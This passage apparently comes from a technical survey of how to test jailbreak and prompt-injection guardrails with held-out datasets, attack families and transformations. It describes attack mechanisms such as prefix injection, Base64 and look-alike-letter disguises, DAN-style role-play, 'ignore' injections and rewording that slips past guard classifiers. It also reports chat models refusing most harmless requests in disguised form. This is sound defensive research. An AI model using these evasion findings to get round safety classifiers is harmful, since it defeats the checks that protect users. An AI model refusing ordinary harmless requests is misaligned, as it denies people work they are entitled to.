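Holding out a dataset changes several things at once, so source shortcuts may not explain the whole gap. In Mosscap, for example, every prompt is an attempt to extract a password and includes the same instructions telling the model to guard it. A random split lets the probe learn those instructions, which are a shortcut, and also what an attempt to extract a password looks like, which a guardrail should learn. LODO removes both from the training data, because no other dataset in the collection specialises in such attacks, so the 20-point fall doesn't show how much each contributed.

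LODO may also create new shortcuts. Enron contains only harmless emails, so its drop in accuracy means that the FPR rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. With Enron held out, most of the emails left in training probably contained attacks, because two of the injection datasets hide attacks in emails. A classifier could then learn to treat emails as suspicious, which would be less likely if it trained on all the datasets.

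Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation, because Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points across five datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. This average excludes BIPIA, a set of injections that is 95% attacks. Including BIPIA raises the average to 41.1 points, so one dataset can dominate it.

Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling the scores. AUROC is undefined for a dataset with only one kind of prompt, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 held-out datasets. Each dataset was scored by a different classifier, and the scores may not be comparable. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. If scores shifted between datasets, the pooled AUROC would fall even if each classifier ranked the prompts in its own held-out dataset well. Some of the ranking failures are real, though, since the AUROC within BIPIA alone was only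 0.655.

To look for shortcuts directly, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many separate features, ideally with one concept each. A classifier gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Let wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight after retraining without dataset i. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A retention near 1 means the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative value means its importance depends on one particular dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and found 14 among the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 22 on Gemma. On Llama, the share counted as shortcuts rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

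Removing the identified shortcuts barely changed the average AUROC on the mixed datasets under LODO, which went from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap. The result doesn't rule out shortcuts in general, though. Fomin suggests that other features made up for the missing ones, and those could carry the same information about a prompt's source.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma:

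| Remedy | Change in overall LODO score (points) |
|---|---|
| Train the classifier to hide a prompt's dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the internal activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from smaller datasets more weight, in inverse proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, using the square root of the size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
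| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Remove the shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The first gave unstable results from run to run, though Fomin acknowledges that better settings may exist. The second removed directions that identify the dataset. These evidently carried information the classifier needed, since removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points. Removing the dataset-identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Information about a prompt's source overlaps with information about whether it is an attack, so it is hard to remove one and keep the other.

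### Datasets compared with attack categories

Instead of one dataset, a developer can hold out every dataset in a broad category. Fomin compared the two approaches on Llama:

| Category | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Hidden injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

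Holding out categories lowered overall accuracy by 2.6 points and AUROC by 2.8 points. Nearly all of the drop in attack detection was in harmful requests, a category made up of AdvBench and HarmBench. Fomin found that prompts from these two datasets produce similar internal activity in the model. When LODO holds out one of them, the other remains in training, so the probe trains on prompts similar to the test prompts. LODO had overstated performance on this category by about 26 points.

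The jailbreak result is less reassuring than it looks, because holding out the category's two datasets apparently left jailbreaks in training, in at least two of the mixed datasets. The small change for injections also needs caution, because the per-dataset results elsewhere in the paper average about 68% for that category, not 62.3%. Detection on LLMail improved by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were removed from training, so related data can also hurt detection.

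Category averages hide large differences between datasets. Under LODO, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, while its accuracy on BIPIA was 63.1%. A developer who can afford both tests should run both, since each exposes failures that the other misses. (Holding out a finer attack family, such as role-play, takes labels on individual prompts.)

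### When LODO misleads

LODO treats every dataset as a new environment, so it is too lenient when several datasets share a source or a method of construction, as AdvBench and HarmBench do. If one team generated five datasets with the same language model, they would count as five tests, but the other four would be in the training data whenever one was held out.

Exact copies cause the same problem. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, and all the duplicated prompts were harmless. Holding out one dataset leaves the copies in the others, so LODO doesn't eliminate this leakage, although Fomin says it does. Removing duplicates before the first training run would fix this and probably make the measured gap larger.

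A harder problem is that the datasets may all differ from the traffic a guardrail will face. Suppose a bank wants to know how often a guardrail would wrongly block its customers' messages. Under LODO, the Llama probe wrongly flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of general instructions, and 17.4% of the emails in Enron. The bank's customers write neither kind of text, so the bank can't estimate its own rate from either figure or their average. It would need to test the guardrail on harmless messages from its own customers.

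The average can also hide a low score on the one dataset that matters. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated a commercial detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections on 16 public benchmarks. They used a single threshold, which prevents a vendor from tuning the detector to each benchmark. On random folds, which produced the paper's headline scores, the detector's F1 was about 98.6%. Under LODO, one benchmark fell far below the average, which they attribute to its role-playing structure. For an operator who expects role-play attacks, that result matters more than the average.

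The gap between the two kinds of split is sometimes small. *Social Engineering Attack Detection in Corporate Communications* (2026) tested simple word-list models on malicious emails, which are neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections. One model's AUROC averaged 0.71 on held-out sources, compared with 0.73 on a random split. A model with so few features can't learn much about the quirks of each source, but it also isn't very good. A small gap shows that the random split barely inflated the score, so a developer choosing between guardrails should compare their LODO scores, not their gaps. The threshold still failed to transfer to one source made up entirely of malicious emails, where the accuracy was 0.29.

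### Leakage in published research

Inflated scores are probably common. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It reports data leakage in 57% of them, but its detailed breakdown gives 65%, or 47 papers, and it doesn't explain the difference. Of the 47, leakage affected all the results in 15 papers and some of the results in 5. In the other 27 it was only likely, typically because a model's undisclosed training data could have included the test set. Both percentages are rough, because leakage was one of the pitfalls on which the reviewers' initial judgements agreed least.

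Only 10 of the 47 papers discussed the problem. The reviewers also found actual or likely reliance on irrelevant features in 22 papers, 2 of which discussed it. Source shortcuts are one form of this broader fault.

Evertz and colleagues tested how much leakage can inflate a score by training a model to find security flaws in code and deliberately adding part of the test set to the training data. Across three datasets, adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost linearly as they added more. The size of the effect may not carry over to guardrails, which read prompts instead of code. The experiment also leaked the test items themselves, which a developer can remove by deduplication, but deduplicating a collection of prompts would still leave the source shortcuts in place.

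## Holding out attack families

To find out how a guardrail copes with a new kind of trick, a developer can remove one kind from the training data and test on it. This is leave-one-family-out testing. Fomin's test on whole categories of datasets was a coarse version of it, and the full version needs a label on every attack. The procedure is as follows:

1. Label each attack with its family.
2. Divide the harmless prompts, which have no family, into training, validation and test sets, keeping each source in one set.
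3. Set aside every attack from one family.
4. Train a guardrail from scratch on the other families. Choose its settings and threshold without using any attack from the held-out family.
5. Record the TPR on the held-out family and the FPR on the harmless test prompts.
6. Train a second guardrail that also sees half of the held-out family, and compare the two on the other half.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every family.

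Without step 6, a low score is ambiguous. A guardrail might catch only 40% of many-turn attacks because it never trained on one, or because such attacks are hard for any guardrail that reads one message at a time. If the second guardrail also catches 40%, the lack of training on these attacks doesn't explain the low score.

Grouping attacks into families takes judgement, and the same guardrail can pass or fail depending on how the families are defined. Once they are defined, the rest of building the split is routine.

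### Three ways to draw families

The easiest labels to use are the names researchers gave their attack methods, but a newly named method often uses an existing technique. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on twelve named families. PAIR and TAP both use a language model to keep refining a prompt until it works. SAA and nanoGCG both add an optimised string. Three more are versions of PAP, which rewords a request persuasively, and they differ only in which model did the rewording. Merging the methods within each group leaves eight families. A developer who held out one version of PAP by name would still be training on the other two.

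Families can also group attacks by mechanism, the reason they work. Wei and colleagues name two mechanisms, competing objectives (as in role-play) and mismatched generalisation (as in encodings). Prefix injection also relies on competing objectives. It tells the model to begin its answer with words such as "Absolutely! Here's". A refusal rarely follows such an opening in ordinary text, so the model tends to answer. When Wei and colleagues changed the opening to "Hello!", the attack stopped working on GPT-4. Mismatched generalisation also covers tricks such as splitting a sensitive word into pieces.

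The third option is to group attacks that have similar embeddings or that produce similar activity in the model under attack. The table shows how each scheme might group four invented attacks, all questions about the stop sign.

| Attack | Name | Mechanism | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long story about Max, who starts every answer with "Max:" | Role-play | Competing objectives | Long stories |
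| The question, with an order to begin "Absolutely! Here's" | Prefix injection | Competing objectives | Short questions |
| The question in Base64 | Base64 | Mismatched generalisation | Encoded text |
| The question in Base64, with an order to begin "Absolutely! Here's" | Base64 | Both | Encoded text |

Grouping by name puts the plain "Absolutely!" attack in its own family, grouping by mechanism puts it with Max, and clustering puts it among ordinary short questions. If a developer holds out prefix injection by name, Max stays in training even though it also dictates how the answer begins. Real attacks overlap in the same way. Wei and colleagues point out that DAN, a widely shared role-play jailbreak, asks for answers that open with the character's name in brackets.

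Attacks that combine mechanisms need a rule of their own. Let M(x) be the set of mechanisms that attack x uses. To hold out mechanism m, train only on attacks with

m ∉ M(x),

and test on attacks with M(x) = {m}. An attack that combines m with something else can't go in training, and in the main test it might be caught by its familiar part, so it belongs in a separate test set.

Two mechanisms are too few for most purposes. Holding out competing objectives would remove role-play, prefix injection and lists of forbidden refusal words all at once, leaving little but obscured text to train on. Narrower mechanisms work better, such as "dictates the opening of the answer" or "forbids the usual words of a refusal". (Encodings and translations can wrap any of these attacks, so they need a separate split.)

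Clusters are most useful for checking the other labels. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, held out eleven named methods in turn and measured how far each was from the methods that remained. For a prompt x and a known method k, they compute p_k(x), roughly the share of method k's own prompts that are at least as unusual for that method as x is. Averaging −log p_k(x) over the prompts of a held-out method Q gives μ_k(Q), which is large when Q looks nothing like k. The separation of Q is

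Δ(Q) = min_k μ_k(Q) − τ,

where τ is the threshold of an alarm meant to go off when attackers switch to an unknown method. The formula takes the minimum because one close relative is enough to make a method familiar.

Separation correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with how often the alarm flagged the held-out method as new, which is partly expected because the alarm uses the same distances. The detection rates are more informative. Two versions of the alarm detected only 46% and 65% of the switches to a held-out method, although strict limits on false alarms account for some of the misses. Several held-out methods evidently closely resembled earlier ones.

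A developer can compute these distances before training and flag each held-out family that has a near neighbour in the training set. Using clusters as the families is riskier because they may form around payloads or prompt length instead of techniques. Clusters based on the same internal activity that a guardrail takes as input will also tend to make the test unusually hard for that guardrail.

### How well detection carries over

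In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the internal activity of five models. On a random split, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. The team then held out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically under 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, on which every type of probe did consistently better.

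Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt. This is only indirect evidence about guardrails, because their probes predicted whether an attack would succeed. Every prompt contained a harmful request, so detecting harm did not help the probes, but a guardrail that separates attacks from harmless prompts can rely heavily on detecting harm.

Scarce data may also have contributed. The best attack on the smallest Llama model worked on about 42 of the 300 requests (14%), while the best attack on the Mistral model worked on more than 90%. The Mistral probes therefore had many more successful attacks to train on, which could explain the exception just as well as the missing safety training does. However, every method used the same 300 requests, which should have made the held-out test easier.

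By contrast, the defence in *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rejected attacks about as well after training on one type of harmful prompt as after training on three. It rescales selected attention heads, components that move information between the words of a prompt, so that the model itself rejects attacks. Training on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings together gave an average rejection rate of 96.6%, while training on just one of the three gave between 96.4% and 98.3%. The version trained only on plain requests, with no jailbreaks, scored 96.4% and let 98.5% of harmless prompts through. The defence has probably learned to recognise the harmful request under the exploit, information that Kirch and colleagues' probes couldn't use. The rejection rates are averages, however, so the defence could still be weak against a particular attack family.

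How well detection carries over therefore depends on the guardrail as much as on the attacks. MTK, which caught 0.2% of one family until it had examples, is at the opposite extreme from *AttentionSwitch*. *The Model's Tell* found both extremes on one set of prompt-leakage attacks. Across eleven models, the End20 detector, which reads the end of the input, had an AUROC of 0.954 to 0.998 on familiar attacks and 0.557 to 0.903 on new ones. The Behavior detector stayed at 0.946 or above on the same new attacks.

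That test held out attack templates at random, so templates similar to the held-out ones could remain in the training set. In a stricter test, the detectors were trained on attacks meant to extract the confidential text word for word, then tested on attacks meant to extract its meaning, for instance through translation. When both the attacks and the confidential text were new, Behavior averaged 0.939, compared with 0.995 when its training included attacks on meaning.

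Some families are so similar that holding one out tests almost nothing. In *BASIS* (2026), a probe trained on any one of six types of prompt injection ranked attacks from all the other types perfectly. All six types, which include "ignore injection", "fake completion" and "combined injection", plant a competing instruction in a text, and a combined injection mixes several of the others.

### A near-perfect score on held-out families

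Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) report one of the highest scores for this kind of split in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. Their detector, AdvGuard, also looks for attempts to extract hidden instructions, which they treat as a different goal from jailbreaking. They trained its classifier on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been held out once.

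| Held-out family | How it produces queries | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang et al. | Repeated paraphrasing | 100% | 0% |
| PLeak | Optimisation against stand-in models | 99.9% | 0% |
| LeakAgent | An AI agent trained to attack | 100% | 0% |
| PromptFuzz | Random mutation of known prompts | 100% | 0% |

The mean TPR was 99.98%. Each test set had about 2,000 examples, half of them attacks, so the classifier missed roughly one attack in 4,000.

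Each example was a cluster of related queries rather than a single prompt. AdvGuard builds these clusters by linking each query in a session to the most similar earlier one, provided the two are similar enough. The classifier receives the pattern of links in a cluster and the similarity score on each link, but none of the words. All four attack programs produce large clusters of similar queries because they send many variations on a request, mostly with the same aim. They differ in how they write the variations, but the classifier's input doesn't include the wording, so for this detector they are close to a single family by mechanism.

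Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. On three collections of real conversations mixed with attacks, AdvGuard's check on individual prompts caught 69% of the attacks. Adding a standard statistical test for unusually large or tightly linked clusters raised this to 100%, and that test needs no training on attacks. After that, the trained classifier only reduced false alarms.

The harmless examples may also have made the test easier. Nayan and colleagues kept the harmless prompts in training and test separate, but they split one pool at random and did not hold out any source, so the classifier could have learned what these particular sources look like. Similarity varies by type of harmless prompt, averaging 0.04 among instructions and 0.31 among prompts for judging sentiment in the set they use to calibrate AdvGuard. On the real conversations, the full system's FPR was between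 1.3% and 3.4%, not zero.

AdvGuard did better on held-out families than in its ordinary tests, where it caught between 91.1% and 100% of attacks mixed into streams of harmless prompts. Novelty should not make attacks easier to catch, so the two tests must differ in other ways. For one, the held-out test used equal numbers of ready-made attack and harmless clusters, while attacks made up only a tenth of the streams.

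The paper reports each family's score, the size of the test sets, and that the held-out family was absent from both training and validation. A reader can't check which harmless collections supplied the test clusters, whether several clusters came from the same run of an attack program, or whether the programs shared a language model or starting prompts. The result is good evidence that AdvGuard recognises large numbers of similar queries from an unfamiliar program, but poor evidence about an attacker who needs only two or three queries, because the classifier judges a cluster only once it has 30. A harder test would include harmless users, from a source absent from training, who rework one request dozens of times, such as a student polishing a cover letter.

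### One guard against two kinds of attack

Even several families that look very different can share the property that a guardrail depends on. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards without retraining them for each family, so theirs is not a leave-one-family-out test. It does show how one fixed guardrail fares as the attack changes. They began with 100 harmful requests in three forms: plain, followed by a ready-made optimised string, and preceded by stock sentences that a genetic search had selected. (A genetic search repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful candidates.) Three of the safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, blocked these shares:

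| Safeguard | Plain request | Optimised string | Stock sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Probe on the model's middle layer | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard classifier | 98% | 98% | 96% |

The filter's results show the limits of grouping attacks by mechanism alone. Optimised strings and stock sentences can both make the model open its answer with agreement, yet the filter stopped every prompt of one kind and none of the other. This is because it reacts only to how the text looks, not to the mechanism that makes the model comply.

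The guard classifier seems indifferent to the family, and a developer might reasonably stop testing there. Alotaibi and Ahmed went on to try an attack in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites the prompt. Attack success, over 300 attempts in each case, was as follows:

| | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard classifier | 0.03 | 0.19 |
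| Prompts tried per request (median) | 720 | 24 |

The genetic search had thirty times the budget, which probably explains much of its higher success rate without a safeguard. Against the guard, rewriting succeeded about six times as often despite having far fewer tries, so budget can't explain that result. Only rewriting succeeded on 55 attempts, only the genetic search on 6, and both on 3.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to what each attack does to the request. The genetic search only adds sentences around the request, and the guard flags the result as a jailbreak. The language model rewords the request itself until it looks innocent. All three forms in the earlier table leave the request word for word in the prompt, so the same clue was probably available to the guard in each. Holding out any one of them would not have tested whether the guard catches reworded requests.

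The guard cut attack success by about 96% under the genetic search but only about 13% under rewriting. The true effects are probably somewhat larger, because the searches against the guard continued from prompts that had already worked on the unguarded model. The comparison also covers only one version of each attack.

### Rules for splitting and reporting

Developers should hold out attacks by mechanism as well as by name, removing from training every named method that shares the held-out mechanism and any attack that combines it with another. They should include at least one split that separates attacks that leave the request readable from attacks that disguise it. Comparing the results with those from a name-based split shows how much the guardrail gains from training on closely related attacks. Developers should settle on the families before seeing any results, because merging a family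 the guardrail handles badly with one it handles well can hide the failure.

The report should then give the score for every family. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark of 18 defences, found that performance varied significantly with the style of jailbreak. *HE-Guardrail* shows how much an average can hide. These are the shares of attacks that three guardrails caught:

| Guardrail | Mean of six families | GCG (optimised strings) | AutoDAN (evolved templates) | ActorAttack (many turns) |
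|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 61.3% | 97.0% | 79.0% | under 2% |
| GradSafe | 37.7% | 23.0% | 96.0% | under 2% |
| JBShield | 23.0% | 28.0% | 54.0% | under 2% |

Llama Guard has the best average, but GradSafe is better against AutoDAN, and none of the guardrails offers real protection against ActorAttack. The averages would not help an operator who expects many-turn attacks.

Scoring each family separately also reveals suspiciously high results. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guardrail caught 80.6% of a large attack set, including 99.6% of one family affected by contamination. Without that family, it caught 78.4%.

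Finally, the report should give the worst family's score alongside the mean, because the mean depends on how finely the attacks are divided into families. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of attacks from each of three versions of PAP and 5% of attacks in Zulu. The mean is 72.5% if these count as four families, but 50% if the versions of PAP are merged. The worst score is 5% either way. When families are small, the lowest score is partly due to chance, so the report should also give the number of prompts behind it. The worst score still matters because an attacker who can choose the family will exploit any real weakness.

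## Holding out transformations such as encoding and translation

Attackers can encode or translate an attack from any family, so a split by family doesn't control for these transformations. If a developer holds out role-play attacks but leaves Base64-encoded attacks in the training set, the guardrail may catch encoded role-play only because it has learned to flag Base64.

Attackers also chain transformations with each other and with exploits. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tests how well models answer questions while jailbroken. Some of its jailbreaks encode the question with a cipher and then place the result in a template.

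### Three ways to hold them out

Suppose a developer has eight transformations: three encodings (Base64, hexadecimal and Morse code), two translations (Zulu and Welsh) and three spelling changes (misspellings, look-alike letters and inserted symbols). Applied singly, they give 8 kinds of prompt. Applied in unordered pairs, they give

8 × 7 / 2 = 28

more, for a total of 36. Counting pairs as unordered means fixing one order for each. Translating into Zulu and then encoding makes sense, while translating a block of Base64 doesn't.

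| What is held out | Kinds removed from training | Kinds left | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transformation (Morse) | 1 single, 7 pairs | 28 | Training on similar transformations doesn't prepare the guardrail for this one |
| A whole class (all encodings) | 3 singles, 18 pairs | 15 | Training on translation and spelling doesn't prepare it for encodings |
| Combinations (all pairs) | 28 pairs | 8 | It can handle each transformation alone but not two together |

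In the first two designs, the main test should use the held-out transformations on their own. Mixed pairs should go in a separate test, as with attacks that combine mechanisms. If a guardrail passes the first design but fails the second, it was probably relying on the other encodings in its training data.

The third design is the easiest to pass for the wrong reason. A Zulu prompt encoded in Base64 looks like any other Base64 text, so a guardrail that flags all Base64 will catch it without decoding it.

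Some guardrails, such as *DecipherGuard* (2025), decode a prompt before classifying it. To hold out Morse code from such a system, a developer has to exclude it from both the decoding step and the classifier's training data.

### The same payload, plain and transformed

A guardrail might catch 70% of one set of plain attacks and 30% of another set in Base64. This doesn't show that Base64 made the difference, because the second set may contain subtler requests. A paired test removes this doubt by using every payload twice. Let yᵢ be 1 if the guardrail flags payload i in plain form and 0 if it doesn't, and let yᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same for the payload after transformation t. With n payloads, the drop due to the transformation is

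dₜ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − yᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾).

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this kind on the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. They took 100 unsafe prompts from the public Aegis dataset and rewrote each in three ways, for a total of 300 transformed prompts. Base64 encodes the request, Code Chameleon hides it in program code, and SmartGPT splits it into pieces inside a template.

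| Form of the prompt | Caught, out of 100 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72 | – |
| Template (SmartGPT) | 50 | 22 |
| Code (Code Chameleon) | 20 | 52 |
| Encoding (Base64) | 12 | 60 |

Every row uses the same 100 payloads, so harder payloads can't explain these drops. Llama Guard caught 72 of the payloads in plain form but only 12 in Base64, so it must have missed at least 60 of those 72 once they were encoded.

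Yang and colleagues describe the three attacks as unseen in Llama Guard's training, but the paired test can't show that novelty caused the drops. Showing that requires a second guardrail trained on the transformation, as in the procedure for families. The test also includes only one attack from each class, so the 12% result applies to Base64, not encodings in general.

Pairing introduces a new form of leakage if the plain version of a test payload is in the training set. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Unread or Unenforced?* with a probe that reads a guardrail's internal activity. They trained the probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then tested it on transformed versions of the same prompts. The highest AUROC was 0.985, but it fell to 0.845 when they trained the probe on half the prompts and tested it on transformed versions of the other half.

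The probe had partly memorised individual prompts. This raised its AUROC by between 0.15 and 0.24 on light disguises such as look-alike letters, but by almost nothing on ciphers that the guardrail's underlying model couldn't decode, because the probe couldn't match an unreadable prompt to one it had memorised. A developer who checked for leakage only on difficult ciphers would therefore miss it. Splitting by payload prevents this leakage.

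### Harmless prompts in the same disguise

A guardrail that flags everything in Base64 will catch every Base64 attack, but it will also block a programmer who wants help with an encoded configuration file. The test of Llama Guard had no transformed harmless prompts, so it could not have detected this fault.

The control is a set of harmless prompts transformed in the same way as the attacks. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) does something similar in its list of risks, pairing a harmless example with a risky one for various kinds of disguise. The harmless prompts should cover the same topics as the attacks and be about as long. Zhang and colleagues used a public set matched by topic, but its harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and its harmless ones 74. Length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.65, and the transformations preserved the difference.

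They ran 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts through two released guardrails, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, as plain text and under 19 transformations. The table gives the number flagged out of 100 for plain text and five of the transformations. Full-width letters are the wide characters used in East Asian typesetting.

| Form | Llama Guard 3, harmful | Llama Guard 3, harmless | WildGuard, harmful | WildGuard, harmless |
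|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 98 | 23 | 99 | 45 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 39 | 75 | 23 |
| Invisible characters inserted | 83 | 29 | 71 | 23 |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Marks added to letters | 79 | 42 | 25 | 5 |
| Words in reverse order | 65 | 29 | 73 | 29 |

When prompts were written in full-width letters, Llama Guard 3 caught 85 attacks, down from 98 in plain text, and flagged 53 harmless prompts, up from 23. The gap between its TPR and FPR shrank from 75 points to 32, a serious loss that would have looked mild if only attacks had been tested.

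WildGuard's results could be misread in the opposite direction. With look-alike letters, it caught 24 fewer attacks but also flagged 22 fewer harmless prompts, so the gap between its flag rates for attacks and harmless prompts only fell from 54 points to 52. A lower threshold might therefore recover much of the lost detection.

Neither guardrail flagged more than 2 of the 100 attacks in any true cipher, and neither flagged any in Base64. Some of these misses matter less than others, because an attack that the protected model can't read is unlikely to do much harm. Llama-3.1-8B, the model underlying Llama Guard 3, could not recover a single prompt from 12 of the 19 transformations. More capable models can read more of them, so a developer should choose transformations by testing which ones the protected model can read.

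An encoded attack often includes a sentence announcing the encoding, and a guardrail may react to that sentence. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding such announcements to unencoded prompts. WildGuard flagged 44 of 100 harmless prompts with one announcement and 45 without it. The researchers found little evidence that either guardrail they tested flags text just because it looks encoded.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, shows that chat models can react much more strongly. Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% of harmless requests in plain text, 83% when the attack template was added around the same text, and 99% when the text was also written in look-alike letters. It refused harmful requests in that last form at nearly the same rate, 98%. Across four chat models, refusals of harmful requests in look-alike letters ranged only from 91% to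 99%, so a test with only harmful requests would have rated the models as nearly equal, even though their refusals of harmless requests ranged from 30% to 99%.

These results measure refusals by chat models rather than flags by a guardrail, but a guardrail test without the control has the same limitation. The team also read eleven papers on attacks that transform their input and two benchmarks of excessive refusal. They found that the attack papers measured refusals on harmful prompts, the benchmarks used untransformed prompts, and neither group tested harmless prompts in an attacker's format.

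### A guardrail trained on transformations

Flagging a format on sight is a bigger risk once a guardrail has trained on transformed attacks. The developers of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tried to prevent it by applying eight transformations to harmless training prompts as well as harmful ones. They then tested eight transformations, three of them absent from training, on about 345 attacks and 450 harmless prompts in Russian. The results for plain text and six of the eight were as follows:

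| Transformation | In training? | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same prompts, plain) | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | No | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | No | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Informal rewriting | No | 30.7% | 10.7% |
| Random capitals | Yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Russian in Latin letters | Yes | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Wrong keyboard layout | Yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |

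Two of the held-out transformations closely resembled ones used in training. For example, the guardrail had trained on text with random capitals, and it missed fewer attacks written entirely in capitals than attacks written in random capitals. Informal rewriting, which changes the words instead of the characters, was not close to any training transformation and caused by far the most misses.

Training on both labels did not fully solve the problem. Averaged over all eight transformations, the guardrail's FPR on harmless prompts was 13.9%, about two and a half times the 5.3% for the same prompts in plain form. (Its FPR on a much larger set of plain prompts was 1.6%, but using that as the baseline would overstate the rise as almost ninefold.) Over six rounds of adding training data, the developers repeatedly found that catching more transformed attacks meant flagging more transformed harmless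 prompts, and vice versa.

They also ran a true hold-out of one transformation on an earlier version. The guardrail missed 35.7% of wrong-keyboard attacks when that transformation was in the training data and 62.6% when it was held out. So about 27 points of the 62.6% miss rate came from not having seen the transformation in training.

Small differences between two versions of a transformation may also matter. At one stage, the training and test versions of the keyboard swap treated a few Russian letters differently, and the guardrail missed 67.5% of attacks. After the developers aligned the two versions and rebalanced the training data, it missed 12.5%. Other changes contributed to the improvement, so the mismatch may explain only part of it. Each prompt's record should still identify the exact code that transformed it, since different versions can share the name "keyboard swap".

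### Learning a new attack from one example

When somebody discovers a new attack, a developer can train the guardrail on it and on imitations of it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built an early benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how far this kind of training reaches. It works as follows:

1. Run six attack strategies on harmful requests from AdvBench to produce a training set, a test set of the same strategies, and a test set of altered variants. Each set uses 100 requests, and no request appears in more than one set.
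2. Give the defence one or more successful examples of each strategy.
3. Have a language model write imitations of each example that ask for other harmful things, with 1,000 attempts per strategy.
4. Train the guardrail on the examples, the imitations and an equal number of harmless prompts.
5. Measure attack success on both test sets, and refusals on ordinary conversations from WildChat.

The best defence fine-tuned Llama Guard 2. After one example of each strategy, it cut attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered variants, averaged over three chat models. These cuts are relative, so an attack that used to work half the time would work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in its altered form.

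Much of the reduction in attack success came from the imitations. When Peng and colleagues only repeated the observed examples, attack success averaged 12% over the two test sets. With the full number of imitations, it was about 1.3%.

The altered variants differ from the originals in these ways:

| Strategy | What the variant changes |
|---|---|
| PAIR (a model keeps refining the prompt) | Adds translation, misspellings and random characters |
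| ReNeLLM (hides the request in a task) | Uses a paragraph to complete, instead of a table or code |
| Skeleton Key (asks for a warning in place of a refusal) | Also dictates the opening of the answer |
| Many-shot (shows the model many harmful answers) | Shows it more of them |
| Crescendo (builds up over many turns) | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher (encodes the request) | Uses Morse instead of a letter shift or character codes |

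Every variant keeps the strategy that the guardrail has just trained on, so the 93.6% measures how well the guardrail handles new versions of known attacks. Testing it on new attack families would require a leave-one-family-out split that also removes imitations of the held-out strategy.

The variants also differ in what is new about them. The cipher variant holds out one encoding while leaving others in training. The PAIR variant is closer to a held-out combination, because ReNeLLM already uses translation, misspellings and random characters. The many-shot variant contains hardly anything new. Averaging over the six therefore hides which kind of novelty the guardrail handles badly.

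Generated variations of training attacks can also introduce a held-out transformation into the training data. If a developer holds out Morse code but lets a language model write free variations on a cipher attack, some of them may be in Morse. The developer needs to check the generated prompts for the held-out transformation before training.

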